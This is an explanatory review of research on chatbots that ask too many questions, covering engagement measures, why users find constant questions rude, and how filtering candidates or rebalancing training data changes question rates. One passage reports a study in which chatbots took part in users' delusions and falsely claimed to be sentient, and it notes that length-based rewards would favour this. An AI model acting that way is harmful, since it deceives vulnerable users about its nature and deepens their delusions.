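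Users did respond more fully to the deeper questions. Their answers averaged 7.4 words, compared with 5.0 for all user messages, and 55% contained a word such as "I" or "my", compared with 37%. Bowden and colleagues treat this as a sign of engagement and intimacy. But a question about someone's feelings calls for a longer and more personal answer than a fun fact does, whether or not the person enjoys giving it. Bowden and colleagues also found that the questions based on fun facts often seemed irrelevant, because Athena asked them without the necessary background.

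When Athena asked users how it could be more interesting, some wanted more personal questions. Others wanted it to say more about itself, or wanted to ask the questions themselves and have it answer.

### Longer conversations and better ones

Bowden and Walker treated conversation length as a sign of quality and found that it was strongly correlated with the number of personal questions. But each question added two exchanges, one to ask it and one to respond to the answer, and longer conversations had room for more questions. In the PerQs test, the number of questions had a correlation of 0.90 with length and only 0.12 with ratings. It therefore accounted for 81% of the variation in length and about 1% of the variation in ratings (the squares of the correlations).

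A long conversation can also be harmful. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes conversations in which chatbots became involved in users' delusions. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, but a developer who rewarded length alone would also reward such messages.

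People who continue a conversation also don't necessarily come back for another. Earlier tests by Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research showed that the reward with the larger effect on session length had the smaller effect on retention. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) finds a similar gap on a website where people compare chatbots. When the first answers took about 2.7 times as long as expected, the share of users who asked a second question fell by 1.8 percentage points. The share who returned on another day within a week fell by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The study is about delays rather than questions from the chatbot, but a developer who wants people to return should measure return visits directly.

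### From first meetings to daily use

Most of this evidence comes from first meetings. "What do you do for work?" is a reasonable question to ask a stranger, but someone who talks to the same assistant every day has already answered it and may be annoyed to hear it again. Huang and colleagues found that even within a single conversation, people asked fewer questions over time, while follow-ups became more common. A chatbot that asks questions at a fixed rate would not make this adjustment.

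See and colleagues paid people to finish a six-turn chat, so even bored crowdworkers had a reason to continue. Athena's users could leave whenever they liked, but most of the users Bowden and Walker studied were new to it. These users rated how interested they were in talking to Athena again, which doesn't show whether they did.

In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the questions in four public collections of chats with general-purpose assistants. Between 17% and 28% of the questions invited the user to explore or reflect, such as "What assumptions are you making?" Many of the others gathered details for a task or kept the conversation going, such as "Would you like me to continue?"

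The researchers matched each exploratory question with an ordinary one from the same family of models and on the same broad topic, then compared the users' next messages. In the three collections of chats with language models, users wrote about 3, 6 and 11 more words after the exploratory questions and were more likely to express curiosity. In the fourth collection, where people had written the assistant's replies, the length of users' messages hardly changed. In a separate study, people found that such questions could encourage exploration, especially when they wanted advice or were doing creative work or research.

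These results fit the earlier finding that the type of question matters, but they do not show that asking a question is better than making a statement. Thoughtful users may also have prompted more exploratory questions, and matching cannot remove all such differences. The study is recent, but many of its chats come from older models, such as GPT-4 and Vicuna. A stronger test would randomly assign regular users of a current assistant to different question rates and record how many still use it a month later.

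## Why do users find constant questions rude?

A chatbot that keeps asking questions controls the conversation and demands answers. It often reveals little in return and sometimes asks for things the user has already said. Any of these could seem rude in a person. Researchers have counted complaints, interviewed users and tested the effects of asking less, but they have not measured how rude users find a chatbot's questions. Users seem to object more to bad questions than to frequent ones, although asking more often makes a bad question more likely.

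### Who controls the conversation

A question limits what counts as a fitting reply. When a chatbot asks about a user's favorite animal, the natural reply is to name one, even if the user would rather talk about something else. *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative* (Hardy, Paranjape and Manning, 2021) contrasts a cocktail party with a job interview. At the party, one guest asks another whether he has any pets, and he tells her about his golden retriever and asks her the same question. At the interview, the interviewer chooses every topic and the applicant answers. A user who expected the first kind of conversation but got the second may feel pushed around, even if the questions are friendly.

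Whittaker and Stenton (1988), in *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues*, worked out rules for deciding who controls a conversation at any moment. They studied four phone calls in which an expert helped a client with a software problem, and sorted everything the two said into four types:

| Type of utterance | Who is in control |
|---|---|
| Statement | The speaker, unless it answers a question |
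| Command | The speaker |
| Question | The speaker, unless it responds to a question or command |
| Prompt, such as "uh-huh" | The listener |

If a turn contains several utterances, only the last one determines who has control. By these rules, a chatbot that ends every reply with a question keeps control for as long as the user answers. A reply that says something else before its question gives away no more control than a question alone.

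In the phone calls, one person kept control for about eight turns on average. Control shifted from one person to the other 56 times. Before 36 of these shifts, the person in control signaled that they had nothing to add, for example with a prompt or a summary. The other 20 were interruptions. A chatbot that always ends with a question never gives such a signal, so a user who wants to change the subject has to interrupt. Hardy and colleagues point out that socialbots force users to do this with explicit commands, which people rarely use with each other.

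People don't always mind when someone else is in control. *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue* (Walker and Whittaker, 1990) applied the same rules to other conversations. When an expert explained to an apprentice how to assemble a plastic water pump, the expert controlled 91% of the turns. The figure was 60% on a radio show about personal finance and 51% in the software calls. The apprentice needed instructions and had little to contribute, but in a casual chat neither side has an obvious reason to lead.

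Users of SlugBot, an earlier socialbot from the university that built Athena, objected to how much it controlled the conversation. Bowden, Juraska and colleagues (2019), in *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling*, collected more than 10,000 conversations from the Alexa Prize, then asked 16 people to use the bot for 20 to 30 minutes in a laboratory and write about it. Almost all of them said its general chat was too controlling. One complained that "the system had more control of the conversation than I did".

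However, some of the same people were happy to let the bot lead in jokes and riddles, where they knew what to expect. They also liked its stories, which it told in installments that ended with questions such as "Beautiful, right?" so that users could say whether they wanted to hear more. Although the bot asked something in almost every reply during a story, conversations that included stories averaged 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.12 for those that included general chat. The stories did not necessarily cause the higher ratings, because people who choose to hear a story may be easier to please. But the lab participants' comments suggest that people can enjoy frequent questions when they have agreed to the activity and can easily stop it.

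### What happened when a chatbot asked less

Hardy and colleagues tested whether users of Stanford's Alexa Prize bot would take more initiative if it asked fewer questions. They measured initiative indirectly, by the length, number of noun phrases and unpredictability of users' replies. To measure unpredictability, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on users' messages and averaged −ln p(reply), where p is the probability the model gave to each reply. A higher average means users said more varied things. On 245 turns the researchers labeled by hand, all three measures tended to rise with the user's initiative.

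One experiment varied a single turn of a scripted conversation. The bot randomly gave each user a question about a food they never tire of, a statement that its own favorite is ice cream, or both. This experiment and a related one on personal statements covered 8,889 turns.

| What the bot said | Length of user's reply (tokens) | Noun phrases | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 4.36 | 1.39 | 21.5 |
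| Statement, then question | 3.74 | 1.49 | 19.5 |
| Question only | 3.55 | 1.42 | 19.1 |

Replies to the statement were 23% longer than replies to the question, a difference of less than one token. Adding a question to the statement removed most of the gain in length and variety, which fits Whittaker and Stenton's rule that only the last utterance counts. The result also depends on the type of question. These questions asked users to name something, so "pizza" was a complete answer, whereas Athena's deeper personal questions drew longer answers than its other messages did.

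Not everyone used the extra freedom. Three graduate students labeled about 50 replies to bare statements and 50 to the bot's usual turns. After a statement, 21 users took medium or high initiative, such as volunteering information or asking a question, compared with 7 after the usual turns. But 22 took none, saying something like "I'm not sure" and leaving the bot to continue, compared with 8 after the usual turns. Developers therefore have some reason to worry that users won't know how to respond to a statement.

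The largest experiment covered 157,363 turns. In the parts of the bot that could work without questions, the researchers removed them from 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of replies. The 100% version still asked some questions because other parts of the bot depended on them.

| Replies with questions removed | Length of user's reply (tokens) | Noun phrases | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.77 | 1.25 | 21.3 |
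| 33% | 3.75 | 1.25 | 21.8 |
| 66% | 3.91 | 1.28 | 21.0 |
| 100% | 4.01 | 1.31 | 21.1 |

Users' replies grew by 6%, or about one extra token in every four replies. Conversations were longest when the bot dropped a third of its questions, but only by half a turn, and the researchers do not mark any of the differences in turns as statistically significant. Removing questions should have made conversations noticeably longer if the questions had been driving many users away, or shorter if they had been keeping users there, but neither happened.

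Average ratings fell slightly as the bot asked fewer questions. Hardy and colleagues suggest that users responded by raising their own topics and questions, which the bot was not designed to handle. This explanation is plausible, but ratings would also have fallen if users liked the questions. The bot also dropped questions at random, so it lost useful ones along with annoying ones. Some users did tell it "you ask too many questions", but the researchers do not report how many.

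In another experiment of 23,783 turns, the bot replaced some of its replies with short acknowledgments such as "I see", which leave the user in control. Doing this a third of the time lengthened users' replies from 4.11 to 4.39 tokens, but doing it more often did not lengthen them further. When the bot only acknowledged what they said, some users, wanting it to contribute something too, answered with "yep" or repeated themselves.

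### A question as a demand

A question is a request for information, and requests can seem impolite even when the listener is free to refuse. In *Universals in language usage* (1978), Brown and Levinson explain politeness as a way of protecting people's "face", or public self-image. eLanguages' *social interaction and face* contrasts *negative face*, the wish to act without interference, with *positive face*, the wish to be liked and approved of. According to a teaching page from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, a request threatens negative face because the listener now has to choose between complying and refusing. Refusing is harder than not doing something that nobody asked for.

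The anthropologist Esther Goody applied similar ideas to questions. Goody's *Towards a theory of questions* (1978) uses evidence from Gonja, a language of Ghana, to argue that a question partly works as a command. Goody's earlier paper, *Towards an ethnographic theory of questions* (1976), argues that questions have implications for status because they require specific responses. A doctor's role entitles them to ask a patient many questions, but a chatbot opened for fun has no such role, which may be why its questions seem presumptuous. However, these accounts describe how people treat each other. Brown and Levinson based theirs on three unrelated languages, and other researchers dispute whether it holds in every culture.

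Some users see a chatbot's questions as a privacy concern. In *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI*, Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo (2024) had 13 people talk to BlenderBot and then ChatGPT for 15 minutes each. In interviews afterwards, the participants described nine kinds of privacy harm, including one the researchers call "interrogation". The term comes from the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who uses it for unwanted questioning, especially when the person feels compelled to answer. One participant found it strange that "the computer is requesting information from me". Another said that BlenderBot had asked only for surface-level information. The interviewers had asked specifically about privacy, so these comments do not show how often users would raise the problem unprompted.

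Unprompted complaints give a better idea of how common this is. In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) analyzed 393,841 exchanges from the version of Chirpy Cardinal that asked a question in nearly every reply. Users objected on privacy grounds in about 0.11% of their responses, for example by saying "none of your business". Some asked whether the bot was spying on them when it had only asked something as ordinary as what they were up to that day. Questions about emotions and living situations drew the most objections, and users were more comfortable discussing pets and general hobbies.

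Of the errors See and Manning identified in the bot's replies, only repetition significantly predicted privacy complaints. This suggests a clear and relevant question can still be unwelcome because of what it asks for.

Asking several questions at once demands more of the user, although the question rate counts them as one reply. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) examines an interviewing chatbot that was instructed to ask one question at a time but asked two or more in 28.7% of the turns that contained any. Participants often answered only the first question, so the extra ones added to the demand without producing much information.

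### An asker who reveals nothing

When strangers get to know each other, they usually both say something about themselves. *Taking turns* (Sprecher, Treger et al., 2013) varied whether this disclosure was mutual in an experiment on first meetings, and found that people liked each other more when it was. A chatbot that only asks questions prompts the user to reveal things while revealing nothing itself.

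Hardy and colleagues' test of personal statements gives some support to this explanation. Users replied with 4.61 tokens on average when the bot gave an opinion, such as that baby pandas are the cutest animals, and 4.15 when it made a general statement, such as that almost everyone likes recess. They often answered an opinion with one of their own. But when a question followed the statement, the type of statement made no significant difference to the reply. The user then had a question to answer and less reason to respond to what the bot had said about itself.

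SlugBot's users also liked hearing its opinions. After a long exchange about dinosaurs, one participant was impressed by its thoughtful, opinionated reply. These results suggest that users want a chatbot to contribute something of its own. They don't show that users feel insulted when it doesn't, and nobody has tested whether such contributions make frequent questions less annoying.

### Asking what the user already said

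A redundant question can seem rude because it suggests that the chatbot wasn't listening. Huang and colleagues argued that people like follow-up questions because they show that the asker has heard the answer. In See and Manning's data, the bot asked a redundant question in 12 of 100 randomly chosen turns. Among the 69 turns in that sample where the user had spoken clearly and had not already complained, the share was higher, at 15.9%, so noisy speech does not explain the problem.

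See and Manning sorted users' expressions of dissatisfaction into eight types. They labeled 3,240 user messages by hand, and a classifier labeled the rest by comparing them with the most similar hand-labeled ones.

| Type of dissatisfaction | Example | Share of user responses |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to stop | "end the conversation please" | 3.68% |
| Doesn't understand the bot | "what do you mean" | 2.28% |
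| Is offensive | Obscene remarks | 1.54% |
| Wants another topic | "change the subject" | 0.59% |
| Criticizes the bot | "you're bad at this" | 0.56% |
| Says the bot misheard or ignored them | "that's not what i said" | 0.24% |
| Objects on privacy grounds | "none of your business" | 0.11% |
| Says the bot repeated itself | "you already said that" | 0.03% |
| Any of these | | 11.56% |

A separate classifier produced the overall share, which is why it is higher than the sum of the individual types. Some of these messages simply end the conversation and are not complaints. The table also has no category for complaints about too many questions. These would probably count as criticism, so the figures cannot show how common they were.

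Most users didn't complain when the bot made a mistake. Of the 100 random turns, 53 contained at least one error, and users immediately expressed dissatisfaction with only 8 of those. Some users helped the bot by explaining the misunderstanding. Counts of complaints may therefore miss a lot of mild irritation.

To find out which errors led to which complaints, See and Manning compared the random turns with 100 turns for each type of dissatisfaction. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each error changes the odds of a complaint when the other errors stay the same. A redundant question nearly tripled the odds that the user would accuse the bot of repeating itself, but did not significantly predict any other type of dissatisfaction, including a wish to stop. They tested 72 combinations of errors and complaints, so a few links of this strength could appear by chance.

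Repetition by the bot caused more trouble. When the main content of its reply was something it had already said or asked, users were significantly more likely to express six of the eight types of dissatisfaction, and the odds that they would ask to stop were almost four times as high. If a user mentions her children and the bot later asks whether she has any, the question is redundant. Asking her twice what she is doing today is repetition, and the second question is also redundant if she answered the first. Users who had already shown dissatisfaction were more likely to criticize the bot or leave, so a bot that answers a complaint with another question risks making things worse.

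Repeated questions can annoy people even when the chatbot has a good reason to ask them. In *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Administration of the Same Questionnaire* (2023), a virtual character asked people the same questions every day. One participant called this "a chore" that had lost its charm after the first few days, while another liked having someone check on them daily. The wording of follow-up questions may also matter. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) compares four kinds of follow-up question. People rated a chatbot that used explanatory questions as more repetitive than one that used clarifying questions (6.31 against 4.63), but their ratings of intrusiveness did not differ significantly across the four kinds. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference in intrusiveness.

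### Predicting which questions will annoy users

See and Manning also trained a model to predict dissatisfaction. It used the conversation and a proposed reply to estimate the probability that the user's next message would express any of the eight types. Its predictions correlated with the automatic labels at only 0.30, and they depended more on whether the user was already dissatisfied than on errors in the reply.

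Users were more dissatisfied after "What happened?" and "What are you doing?" than after most common questions, and less dissatisfied after "Did you have fun?" The bot often repeated questions like "What happened?" after an unclear or negative answer, when the conversation was already going badly, so the wording may not have caused the dissatisfaction.

The researchers then used the model to choose replies in 270 situations where a good reply was possible. The chatbot generated twenty candidates for each, and an evaluator blindly compared the one the model predicted would cause the least dissatisfaction to a random alternative. The evaluator preferred the model's choice 46.3% of the time and the random one 35.6%, and had no preference in the rest. The model can therefore help a bot ask a better question. It is less likely to identify when the bot should not ask one, because almost all the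 replies it learned from contained a question.

### The number of questions or their quality?

The evidence for poor quality is stronger. See and Manning linked repetition to complaints and users leaving. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, reached a similar conclusion from 400 conversations with four chatbots. Students talked to the chatbots and rated the conversations, and trained annotators marked 16 kinds of behavior in every reply. The behaviors most closely related to the ratings included redundancy, irrelevance, ignoring the user and a lack of empathy. These faults can spoil statements as well as questions, and the annotators did not count questions separately.

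The evidence that users object to the number of questions is weaker. Some users complained about it directly, and SlugBot's users disliked its control of the conversation, but they also said that it didn't take their responses into account. Removing questions from Stanford's bot did not improve ratings or noticeably lengthen conversations. Few crowdworkers objected even when See and colleagues' PersonaChat model asked a question in almost every reply.

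No study has separated the effect of how often a chatbot asks questions from the effect of how good those questions are. Hardy and colleagues changed how often the bot asked, but did not control the quality of the remaining questions. See and Manning studied different kinds of errors, but their bot asked a question in nearly every reply. Researchers would need to vary the number of good and bad questions separately, then ask users how rude the chatbot seemed. They would also need to vary control and disclosure separately, since replacing a question with a personal statement changes both. The answer may differ for current assistants, because the users who complain about ChatGPT's closing offers chose the topic themselves.

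Even if the quality of the questions is the main cause, their number still matters. Suppose that 12% of a chatbot's replies contain a redundant question, as in See and Manning's sample, and that the risk is the same for each reply and independent of the others. The chance that a user gets at least one redundant question in ten replies is then 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. If the chatbot asks half as often and its questions are no better, the chance falls to about 46%. The real risk probably grows during a conversation, because the user has given more information that the chatbot might ask for again.

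## Why does filtering the candidates fail when all of them are questions?

The simplest way to make a chatbot ask less is to generate several candidate replies, delete the ones that contain a question and send the best of the rest. Engineers tend to try this first because it takes only a few lines of code and no retraining. But a filter can only choose among the replies the model has produced. If every reply contains a question, the filter deletes them all and the system has nothing to send.

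### How often nothing is left

Suppose each candidate contains a question with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all N candidates contain one is:

P(no statement) = q × q × … × q = q^N

| q | All 5 candidates are questions | All 20 are questions | Smallest N that brings the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.2% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 29 |
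| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 299 |

The last column comes from solving q^N < 0.05, which gives N > ln 0.05 / ln q. When q is close to 1, this is roughly 3/(1 − q), so if statements become ten times rarer, the system needs about ten times as many candidates.

A filter therefore works well on a model that asks too many questions but has not collapsed. See and colleagues' baseline model asked a question in half of its replies, so five independent candidates would nearly always include a statement. The method fails when the question rate q reaches about 0.9.

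A 5% failure rate applies to every turn, so over ten turns the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reducing the ten-turn chance to 5% would take 51 candidates per turn at q = 0.9 and 525 at q = 0.99.

The value of q can also differ a lot between turns. Suppose it is 0.8 on half of a chatbot's turns and 1 on the other half. The average is 0.9, and the table gives a 12% failure rate for that value with twenty candidates. The actual rate would be about 51%, because extra candidates don't help on the turns where q is 1.

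Some sampling settings, such as the 90% limit that Paranjape and colleagues placed on word choices, can raise q to 1. Suppose that "What", "How", "Do" and "Did" share 92% of the probability for the first word of a turn, and many statement openings share the other 8%. The four question words already pass the 90% mark, so the sampler discards everything else. All twenty candidates then start with a question word, which would happen only about 19% of the time without the limit.

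### Why similar candidates make it worse

The formula assumes that the candidates are independent. If twenty candidates instead fall into five groups of four, and the replies in each group differ by only a word or two, then each group is either all questions or all statements. At q = 0.9, this raises the chance that the filter deletes everything from 12% to 59%, the same as with five independent candidates.

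Beam search tends to produce similar candidates, because the most probable partial replies often share an opening. According to *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), the candidates often differ only in punctuation or the form of a word, so a ranker has little to choose between. *Creative Beam Search* (2024) describes the same problem. *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2019) points out that a system that can only pick from the candidates it has found is much less likely to get the best reply if they are all alike.

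*Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov, Miller and colleagues, 2018) lists the fifteen candidates that beam search found for one turn of a randomly chosen conversation, using a small model trained on PersonaChat. Fourteen contain a question. Twelve begin with "do you like animals?", and most of these go on to mention beaches, monkeys or both. The only one without a question is "i like to talk about strangers."

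The researchers then changed the search but kept the same model. Their method, iterative beam search, runs beam search fifteen times, rejects partial replies that are too similar to those from earlier runs, and keeps the best reply from each run. Seven of the fifteen candidates they print for this method are statements. Across all the conversations, the ratio of distinct word pairs to words among the candidates rose from 0.12 to 0.41.

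Crowdworkers rated the two methods almost equally, at 2.70 and 2.67 out of 4, but they saw only the reply each system sent, which was the most probable candidate. The extra variety would matter more to a filter, which needs at least one statement among the candidates. The example shows that a model can sometimes produce a statement even when a set of its candidates contains only questions, though one turn from an old model is too little evidence to tell how often a wider search would help.

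Diverse beam search and random sampling also produce more varied candidates. Diverse beam search divides the candidates into groups and penalizes words that appear in more than one group. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) started with sets of five replies from beam search and repeatedly replaced the reply that added the least variety with the next most probable one, until the set was diverse enough in meaning or the alternatives ran out. The final sets were still much less diverse than those from sampling. But if the model gives statements almost no probability on some turn, a more varied set will mostly be a wider range of questions.

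### The cost in delay

Generating extra candidates makes users wait longer. A short wait may not matter, since Cho and colleagues found no noticeable link between delay and ratings as long as responses took less than 3.5 seconds on average.

That figure covers the whole turn, and generating the candidates can take up much of that time. Paranjape and colleagues report that their language model was typically the slowest component, and they shortened the conversation history they gave it to save time. In the 2022 version, Chi and colleagues found that generation took just under a second on average and up to two seconds. Their system started generation at the beginning of every turn, before it was clear whether the bot would use the result.

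A system could also draw one candidate at a time and stop at the first statement. This would take ten draws on average at q = 0.9 and a hundred at q = 0.99. Some turns would take much longer, so the developers would still need a time limit and a fallback reply to send when it ran out.

### When only one statement survives

A filter can also do harm when it leaves something to send, because the ranker cannot pick the best candidate if only one remains. The next table shows how many statements would remain after filtering twenty independent candidates.

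| q | None | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 5.8% | 93.1% |
| 0.9 | 12.2% | 27.0% | 60.8% |
| 0.99 | 81.8% | 16.5% | 1.7% |

At q = 0.9, two statements survive the filter on average, but on 39% of turns the ranker has one candidate or none. Sets this small are common in practice. In Cho and colleagues' validation data, 38% of turns had only one candidate, although their filters targeted other faults.

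The surviving statement may be dull or off topic. If a share g of the model's statements are good replies, each candidate has a probability of (1 − q)g of being a good statement. The chance that there are none among N candidates is:

P(no good statement) = (1 − (1 − q)g)^N

If 90% of candidates are questions (q = 0.9) and half of the statements are good, the chance that a set of twenty contains no good statement is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The filter would leave the user with a poor reply, or no reply, on more than a third of turns. If half of the questions were good too, an unfiltered set of twenty would contain no good reply only about once in a million turns. This comparison assumes that statements are as likely to be good as questions. They may be worse on turns where the model is very likely to ask a question, since the few statements that appear are replies to which it assigned a low probability.

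A better ranker cannot help when filtering leaves only one candidate. When See and Manning used predicted dissatisfaction to choose among twenty candidates, an evaluator preferred the chosen reply to a random candidate more often than not, excluding ties. With only one candidate left, the chosen reply and the random one would be the same.

### One turn, worked through

Suppose a user says she has finally finished painting her kitchen and it took three weekends. The model generates five candidates, and the ranker scores each from 0 to 1. The table compares a filter, which deletes every reply that contains a question, with a rule that deletes only the questions.

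| Candidate | Score | After filtering | After cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That must be a relief. Which room is next?" | 0.86 | Deleted | "That must be a relief." |
| "What color did you choose?" | 0.81 | Deleted | Nothing left |
| "Three weekends? Did anyone help you?" | 0.64 | Deleted | Nothing left |
| "Do you enjoy painting?" | 0.40 | Deleted | Nothing left |
| "Kitchens are useful rooms." | 0.12 | Kept | Kept |

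The filter sends the lowest-scoring candidate, "Kitchens are useful rooms". If the model had produced "Is it a big kitchen?" in its place, the filter would have nothing to send. Cutting the question from the top candidate gives a better result, because that candidate is a mixed reply whose first sentence responds to what she said.

A developer might instead subtract 0.5 from the score of every reply that contains a question. The top candidate would fall to 0.36, still well above the remark about kitchens, so the bot would ask which room is next. Unlike a filter, a penalty always leaves the bot a reply to send, but if all five candidates were questions, each would lose 0.5 and the bot would send the same one as before.

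A more lenient filter deletes only replies that end in a question mark. In Kulikov and colleagues' beam search example, this would remove three candidates and keep twelve, eleven of which still ask the user something, such as "do you like animals? i want to live at the beach." The strict filter would leave only the remark about strangers.

### What cutting can and cannot save

Cutting the questions out of the candidates fails only when every candidate is a question-only reply. Let m be the probability of a mixed reply and o the probability of a question-only one, so that q = m + o. The filter then fails with probability (m + o)^N, and cutting fails with probability o^N. If m is 0.6, o is 0.3 and N is 5, the filter fails on 59% of turns and cutting fails on 0.2%. If every reply that contains a question is question-only, m is zero and the two methods fail equally often.

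In Kulikov and colleagues' example, cutting the questions would leave twelve statements instead of one, but eight of them would be about wanting to live at the beach, so the ranker would still have little variety to choose from. The system would also have to remove only the question itself, because the eleven mixed replies all start with the question, and cutting everything from there onwards would leave nothing of them.

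Removing only the question can leave a reply that makes less sense. In Chi and colleagues' sample reply about pizza, the bot approves of the user's choice of pepperoni, asks what cheese they like best and adds, "Mine is mozzarella." Without the question, the bot seems to say that mozzarella is its favorite topping. Cutting the last sentence too leaves "That's a good choice", which makes sense but gives the user little to respond to.

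### How Chirpy Cardinal handled it

According to See and Manning, when the 2020 version of Chirpy Cardinal chatted about everyday life, it chose each reply from twenty candidates. It first removed any that reused a three-word sequence from earlier in the conversation. It then normally kept only those with a question and sent the longest, because longer replies tended to be more substantive and interesting.

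The exception was the rule that ended a discussion when fewer than a third of the candidates contained a question. With twenty candidates, this required at least fourteen statements before the system removed repetitive ones. A filter on questions may send a statement when it is the only one left, but this system did so only when more than two-thirds of the model's candidates were statements.

The rule depended on the model sometimes favoring statements. If the candidates were independent, the rule would end the discussion on 61% of turns at q = 0.3 and on 6% at q = 0.5. At q = 0.9 it would almost never end it, and the bot would keep asking until the user changed the subject or complained. In practice, discussions averaged only 2.75 bot replies, including the handwritten opening question. When the developers let them run longer, the model often derailed them with a poor reply after a few turns.

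The model in the 2022 version asked a question in nearly every reply, so an exception based on the share of questions would rarely have applied. Chi and colleagues allowed one question in each stretch of open-ended chat and cut any later ones. They also report that, before choosing a reply, they filtered out questions after the first turn, among other things. The bot moved on to another activity after five turns.

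Elsewhere in the bot, the developers started sentences for the model to complete, then deleted all questions. For example, they would supply "A hoagie is a great choice! I especially love" and the model would add "mine with a little cheese and bacon!" Because the developers' part was a statement, a statement always remained after the deletion, but this approach requires someone to write a suitable opening for each situation.

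Chi and colleagues do not report how often cutting the questions left an empty reply, or how it affected ratings. Their sample replies suggest that the model usually included a statement, which would make cutting a reasonable choice, but it did not change the model's tendency to ask. The model also began to say goodbye after seven turns, which the researchers traced to the short conversations in its training data. They handled this similarly, by blocking a list of farewell phrases and ending the chat before the seventh turn.

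### What users hear when nothing is left

A system that may run out of candidates needs a *fallback*, a reply to use when none are left. Both versions of Chirpy Cardinal had two. The bot first tried a reply from its language model with the questions removed. If that failed, it used a prepared line such as "Sorry, I'm not sure how to answer that."

Paranjape and colleagues considered the prepared line a poor experience that made users feel ignored and misunderstood. They found that generated fallbacks could work well because they responded to what the user had said. But a generated fallback comes from the same model as the rejected candidates. If that model has collapsed into questions, filtering out questions will probably leave no fallback either, and the user will hear the prepared apology.

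The fallback often led to another question. In the 2020 version, a different part of the bot immediately added a prompt to move the conversation in a new direction. In one of the team's sample conversations, the user asks what the bot finds interesting. The bot falls back on saying that it likes the violin, then asks whether the user would like to talk more about Neo, a character from *The Matrix* who came up earlier. When no other part of the bot had a prompt, the bot asked, "So, what are you interested in?"

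A filter meant to reduce questions can therefore produce an apology followed by a question about something else. This is often worse than a relevant follow-up question, because the chatbot still asks a question and also drops the user's topic.

Conversations with more fallbacks received lower ratings. The fallbacks may not have caused the low ratings, because the bot used them when it had no good reply, and those conversations were probably already going badly. A developer who adds a filter should count how often it triggers a fallback, because the question rate could fall just because the filter replaced many of the questions with apologies.

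Reducing q avoids these problems more effectively than increasing N. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the chance that five candidates are all questions drops from 59% to 8%, with no added delay. With q still at 0.9, even twenty candidates would all be questions 12% of the time. At q = 0.6, an average of two of the five candidates would be statements, so the ranker could usually choose between questions and statements.

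## How does rebalancing the training data change what the model says?

Rebalancing, unlike a filter, changes what the model writes. Developers alter the proportions of questions and statements in the fine-tuning data so that more of the model's candidate replies are statements. How well this works depends on which kinds of conversation the added statements appear in. A dataset with as many statements as questions can still produce a model that asks a question nearly every time someone mentions a bad day, if few of the statements are replies to messages like that. No one appears to have published a controlled test of rebalancing as a remedy for question collapse, but experiments on related habits suggest that it can work and show how it can go wrong.

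### The procedure

Developers first label every reply in the training data as question-only, mixed or statement-only. They then work out the share of each type, both overall and for each kind of message being answered, such as emotional news, a direct question or a one-word answer. Each kind of message needs a few hundred replies, because in a sample of only 20, a true question rate of 70% could come out as 50% or 90%.

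The next step is to choose a target for each context, based on what the chatbot is for. In *Substance over Style* (2025), people ranked five coaching chatbots. Two that mainly interrogated users had win rates of 35% and 3%, one that gave directions had 42%, and two with a more facilitative style had 58% and 61%. All five figures are multiples of 1/31, so there were probably about 31 raters. The gap between the two interrogating chatbots suggests that what a chatbot asks matters as well as how often it asks.

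The developers then change the data, fine-tune the original model again, and have it generate several replies to each message in conversations they kept out of training. They should count the questions in these replies before a filter or ranker removes any.

### Ways to change the proportions

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 replies, of which 4,000 are question-only, 3,000 are mixed and 3,000 are statements. Its question rate is 70%. Each of the changes below lowers the rate to 50%.

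| Change | Question-only | Mixed | Statements | Question-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 40% |
| Drop all question-only replies | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0% |
| Drop questions of both kinds at random | 1,714 | 1,286 | 3,000 | 29% |
| Add 4,000 statements | 4,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 29% |
| Strip the question from 2,000 mixed replies | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 40% |

Dropping question-only replies from the training data removes the kind that would be left empty when a system cuts questions from its candidate replies. But it also discards 40% of the data and leaves the model no examples of short, necessary questions such as "Which one?"

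Developers who want to drop only some of the questions could start with the most generic. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, measured how generic a reply is by the variety of messages it follows:

H(reply) = −Σ p(message | reply) log₂ p(message | reply)

A reply that follows only one message in the data has an entropy of 0. One that follows eight different messages once each has an entropy of 3. The researchers removed replies with entropy above a threshold, which took out 7.0% to 8.5% of the message-reply pairs in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, depending on how they grouped similar sentences. They also tried removing messages that drew many different replies. Models trained on the filtered data gave more varied replies by automatic measures, but the researchers did not count the questions or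 ask people to judge the replies. If applied only to questions, this method would remove "What do you do?" long before a question about spots on tomato leaves. If applied to all replies, it would also remove generic statements such as "I don't know", which could offset some of the change in the balance between questions and statements.

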